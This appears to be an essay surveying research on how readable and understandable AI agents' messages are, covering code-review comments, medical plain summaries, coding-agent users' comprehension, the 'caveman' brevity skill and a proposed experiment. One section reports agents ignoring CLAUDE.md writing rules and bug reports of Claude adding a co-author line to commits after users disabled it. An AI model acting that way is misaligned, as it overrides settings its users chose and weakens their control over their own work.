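In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation started with a reviewer's comment on particular lines of code. Human reviewers' comments averaged 67.2 to 72.8 on reading-ease scores, and AI agents' comments averaged 43.0 to 43.9. The researchers conclude that people write significantly more readable comments, but they didn't test whether anyone understood either kind.

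The difference is large, but names from the code can easily produce a gap that size. A human reviewer in the study asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" If the name counts as one word of six syllables, the question scores about 30. With a two-syllable name, it would score about 72. Anyone who works on that code would find the two versions equally clear.

Agents and human reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments. On code written by people, 87.7% of the agents' comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31.3% of the human reviewers' comments. The humans often asked questions instead. A short question gets a better score than a diagnosis, whoever writes it, so although the agents' comments may well be harder to read, this comparison can't show by how much.

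*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) tested whether such scores predict trouble in real conversations. It analysed more than 84,000 chats about money and health that American users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. It counted a user repeating an earlier request, or saying that a reply was confusing, as a sign of difficulty, and then examined the replies that came before.

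In the finance chats, the Flesch score of the replies had no clear relation to repeated requests. Replies that scored as easier to read were followed by slightly more complaints of confusion, with the odds rising by about 1% per point. The ratio of content words to function words such as "the" or "of", a rough measure of information density, didn't predict repeated requests or complaints by itself. Short replies with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as replies got longer.

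These are correlations, and a user may repeat a request because the answer was wrong rather than unclear. The chats also took place from July to October 2025, before most of the complaints about dense writing, and were with chatbots, not coding agents. Still, the results give a team little reason to set its agents a target score of 60 to 70.

### Four better measurements

A better test is to give the message to a reader and record what happens next. Researchers can record several things, each of which can mislead in a different way.

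| What to record | For the invented message | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about the content | Does the bug still occur? | Covers only the facts that someone thought to ask about |
| Reading time | How long does the owner take to reach a decision? | A short message is quick to misread |
| Decisions | Does the owner release the program only if it is safe? | A lucky guess looks like understanding |
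| Requests for an explanation | Does the owner ask what "B" is? | People who misread a message, or give up on it, ask nothing |

Reading time should include any time the owner spends asking the agent what it meant or opening the code to find out. Otherwise, the nine-word message will have a shorter reading time than any clear one.

Readers who ask no follow-up questions may have ignored the text rather than understood it. In the code-review study, when an AI agent started the review, 85% to 87% of conversations ended after its first comment. People probably ignored many of these comments, since projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

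The most useful way to evaluate an agent's final message is to test whether it helps users make good decisions, because they usually have to act on it. Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar test when they had contractors judge whether a model's maths solutions were correct.

### Summaries that readers like but misunderstand

Much of the evidence from real readers comes from medical studies in which models rewrote research abstracts as plain summaries for the public. These studies did not test the prose of coding agents.

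*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written summaries of 50 abstracts with summaries by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote six versions for each abstract. The researchers told it to make one simple, one informative, one coherent, one faithful, and one all four. They gave no such instruction for the sixth. They recruited 150 people without medical training through an online job site and collected 1,346 complete responses. For each response, a participant rated a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results.

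GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read on three readability formulas, and readers rated them about as highly as the human-written ones. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The versions GPT-4 wrote when told to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

The researchers don't know what made the human summaries better. Length doesn't obviously explain it, since the human summaries were the shortest. GPT-4 may have left out some of the answers. However clear a summary's sentences are, a reader can't use it to answer a question about a study's methods if it doesn't mention them. The distinction matters to developers, who would have to fix missing facts and confusing wording in different ways.

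*Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* found a similar gap between how clear readers considered a text and how well they understood it. Simplifying ChatGPT's answers raised their average Flesch score from 36.5 to 70.2. Researchers then showed the simplified versions to 514 people. At least 89.5% called each version clear, but only 63.0% understood one of them correctly, while 87.4% understood another.

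Some results favour AI text. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, editors and laypeople who didn't know who had written each summary judged ChatGPT's to be at least as good as the researchers'. The two previous studies give reason to distrust such opinions. SciCommBites, a site about research on science communication, reports a study by Markowitz in which readers understood AI-written summaries better. But Markowitz compared them with the text that researchers normally publish, and even researchers' "significance statements" for outsiders are often full of jargon.

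*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model and a more ambitious remedy. Fifty people without medical training each read summaries of six studies. For the first three studies, they read a summary by an expert. For the other three, each person first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary for them. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones, a gain of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse.

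Everyone read the expert summaries first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The readers had also questioned the chatbot before they saw the personal summary, and may have learned some of the answers that way. If so, the conversation was what helped them, and users of coding agents could benefit in the same way because they can ask questions during a session.

The readers' ratings in this study had almost no relation to their comprehension scores. Guo and colleagues had found a weak positive relation among their most reliable responses. Either way, a developer who asks users whether a message was clear will mostly learn how clear it seemed to them, not how well they understood it.

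### What agent users know about their own code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding of code instead of prose. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, in up to 50 minutes. Half of the students, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

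The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from the snippets in the questions. Some questions were about which functions it contained, and others were about how the page would change if a line were different. Students who had used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

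In a second task, all the students had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. But among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the chatbot did better.

The agent showed its users each change and a summary of what it had done. Nobody varied the wording of those summaries, so the study can't show whether plainer ones would have helped. It does suggest that any benefit would be limited. Students who accepted edits automatically understood less of their code, and a plainer summary wouldn't help students who didn't read it. People also learn things from writing code that they may not learn from reading about it.

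But an owner may not need that knowledge. To decide whether to turn on a setting, a shop owner has to know what it does, but not which functions carry it out. A test like this one would therefore be too demanding for agents' messages, and a test of those should measure whether readers understand enough to make the decision in front of them.

### Does plain wording help experts?

Many people who read agents' messages are programmers, and some of them like the jargon. Legal language is a good comparison because lawyers also defend a dense style as precise. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), an article by Martínez, Mollica and Gibson that Clark and colleagues cite, reports that people remembered and understood contract passages better without features such as rare jargon and clauses in the middle of other clauses. *Even lawyers do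 not like legalese* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports that lawyers also remembered and understood less when a passage was in legalese, and that they considered the plainer contracts just as enforceable.

In the invented sentence "The tenant, unless the landlord, having received notice, agrees otherwise, shall pay", the nested clauses force the reader to hold "the tenant" in mind until "shall pay". Knowing tenancy law doesn't make that easier. Similarly, knowing how to program shouldn't make it easier to follow the long links between words that Clark and colleagues found in most recent models' conversations.

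In other ways, contracts and agents' reports have nearly opposite faults. Contracts tend to be long and repetitive, and they define their terms. An agent's message may be short, with no definitions and many of its connecting words missing. Breaking up nested clauses won't clarify a message like "Repro holds", which has none. The legal experiments are good evidence that bad sentences are harder to read even for experts, but they don't show that experts need every term explained.

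Explanations may even get in an expert's way. Wang and colleagues describe research on the "expertise-reversal effect", in which instruction that helps beginners becomes redundant or even harmful for people who know more. A programmer who has to read past a definition of "API" in every message is an example. A good rule for experts might therefore keep full sentences and clear structure but leave out definitions of standard terms. Labels that the agent made up still need defining, since even experts won't know them.

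Letting readers judge their own knowledge is also risky. In Guo and colleagues' study, only 21% of those who called themselves experts on a topic answered all three questions correctly, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered it. People with medical training couldn't take part, so these "experts" were probably overconfident, and they also spent less time on the task. A program's owner who thinks they know what "B" is may skim in the same way.

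### Do agents keep following a writing rule?

A rule can help only if the agent follows it. Jadhav writes that models read the writing rules in CLAUDE.md and ignore them. Rules against "load-bearing", for example, didn't keep the word out of later models' writing. Even settings don't always work. Claude Code can add a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit. Users can turn this off, but several bug reports describe Claude writing the line itself after they did.

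People usually write these reports just after seeing an agent break a rule, so the reports can't show how often agents obey. They also don't show whether a rule loses its effect during a long session or had little effect from the start. Repeating the rule just before the final message could help if its effect fades, but won't help much if the agent's habit is too strong from the start.

A developer could test whether a writing rule fades during long tasks by running the same tasks with and without the rule, and asking for a report after 5, 50 and 200 tool calls. If the two sets of reports differ at first and then become alike, the rule is fading. Any count of banned phrases should include the phrases the model substitutes for them.

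### What caveman talk saves and costs

People have tested the caveman skill more than most writing rules, mainly because its claimed saving of about 65% of tokens is easy to check. Several people who tried it on programming tasks found much smaller savings.

| Test | Task | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | Agent tasks in Claude Code, with the skill forced on | 8.5% of output |
| Cavaglione | 101 real programming problems, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% |
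| Spatie | One developer's daily work | 5% to 20%, by estimate |

*Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, describes the token saving it reports as a maximum, because an agent won't always load the caveman skill by itself. In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione (2026) found that the agent used more tokens than usual in a third of the tasks.

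The advertised 65% may still be right for prose alone. If the skill cuts prose by that much and leaves code unchanged, a total saving of 8.5% would mean that prose makes up about 13% of the agent's output (8.5 ÷ 65). Almost everything the user has to read is in that 13%, so the skill makes the messages much harder to follow for a small reduction in cost.

Asking a model to be brief may save as many tokens as the skill does. A developer called max-t-dev compared the skill with the two-word instruction "be brief." on 24 prompts. Answers averaged 419 tokens with the short instruction and 401 to 449 with different versions of the skill. A second Claude model graded the answers and found that every version included all the key points, though a model can probably follow fragments that would confuse a person. This was a small test, reported in a forum post, but it doesn't support the idea that an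 agent has to leave out words like "a" and "the" to save tokens.

Users sometimes also write their prompts in caveman style, which can raise the total cost. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), removing small words saved about 15 tokens per prompt, but GPT-5.4's answers grew by 18 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 13. Since developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, the total cost rose by 15.4% for GPT-5.4 and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only GPT-4o became slightly cheaper.

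Compressing the answers did save money in the same study. In the best case, GPT-4o answered a set of school science questions with the same accuracy at about a third of the cost. So an instruction to be brief doesn't have to make a model less accurate, although strong length penalties in training have done so. However, a program can check the answers to these questions, and a correct answer doesn't show whether a person could follow the explanation.

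Short explanations may also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Friedman and others varied the length of a model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people detected the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. The developer at Spatie found that the extra explanation sometimes reveals a wrong assumption before it leads to bad software. These are reasons to avoid caveman style for complicated work, but the experiment is also a reason not to simply ask for more detail.

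### What gets lost in a simpler version

Simplifying a text can remove facts or add false ones. *FactPICO* (2024) reports a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in summaries of medical research. GPT-4 and Llama 2 added more false information than Alpaca, whose summaries raters considered more factual. All three models are now old.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, still had some of this trouble in the *ReLay* study. When it had no information about the reader, 97.6% of its simplified claims agreed with the original abstract. When it adapted the summary to a reader, the share fell to between 92.3% and 95.2%, depending on the method. The researchers also checked the explanations that GPT-5.2 had added against excerpts from medical papers. The excerpts supported 64.2% of these explanations without personalisation and 48.8% to 53.7% with it. An unsupported explanation may still be true, since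 each check used only five excerpts. GPT-5.2 was also the judge, though medical annotators checked a sample of its verdicts.

Explanations are a likely place for errors because the model has to add information the source doesn't contain. This is a problem for any rule that requires an agent to define its terms. The risk is greatest for a separate translator, which can't look up what a label meant.

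Some researchers have experts check for such losses. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiologists each rated 500 simplified reports on whether they contained anything misleading and whether they kept all the information a patient or doctor might need to act on. For *Translating Legalese* (2023), a legal professional read every AI summary of a court opinion before the public saw it. The researchers warn of a tradeoff between precision and accessibility. The programmer who maintains the code could check agents' messages in the same way.

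The check needs someone who knows what the original meant, as a one-sentence summary of a complaint on the Julia forum shows. In the original paragraph, from *I don't want to read LLM output*, the writer explained that AI prose is bad because it "has no regard for the audience". Another participant asked "Did I lose anything?" after posting a model's summary of the paragraph in *Asides on AI prose quality*.

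The model had dropped the remark about the audience, but the writer objected to the missing point about hierarchy instead. The paragraph hadn't mentioned hierarchy, although the sentence before it said that bullet points don't make writing structured. A participant pointed out that the model couldn't read the writer's mind, and the writer admitted having been "less than precise".

The model's summary left out one point that was in the paragraph. It also lacked a second point, but the model could hardly have supplied that one because the paragraph didn't contain it. The person who posted the summary saw nothing wrong with it. An agent's user is in a worse position, because they usually have only the short version and can't compare it with anything.

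### A test of a plain-language skill

None of these studies had people read an agent's final messages written with and without a plain-language skill. The medical studies tested prose on readers, but that prose came from chat models summarising finished research. Zhong and colleagues scored agents' prose without testing readers, and Balepur and colleagues tested agents' users on code.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. An agent would finish each of a set of tasks once, to keep the facts the same, and then write three final messages about it: one with no writing rule, one with an instruction to be brief, and one with the skill. Some readers would own the software and others would be new to it. Each reader would be timed while reading one message, asking the agent any questions, and deciding what to do next. A programmer who knew the task would check all three messages for missing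 facts.

The researchers should compare the skill with the instruction to be brief, because the skill may help only by making messages shorter or longer. They should also record the length of each message to see whether readers benefit from the wording or only from the change in length.

The number of readers needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 60% of readers make the right decision without the skill and 75% with it. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), the researchers would need about 150 readers for each kind of message. That is as many as Guo and colleagues recruited for their whole study, but each reader would have to read only one message.
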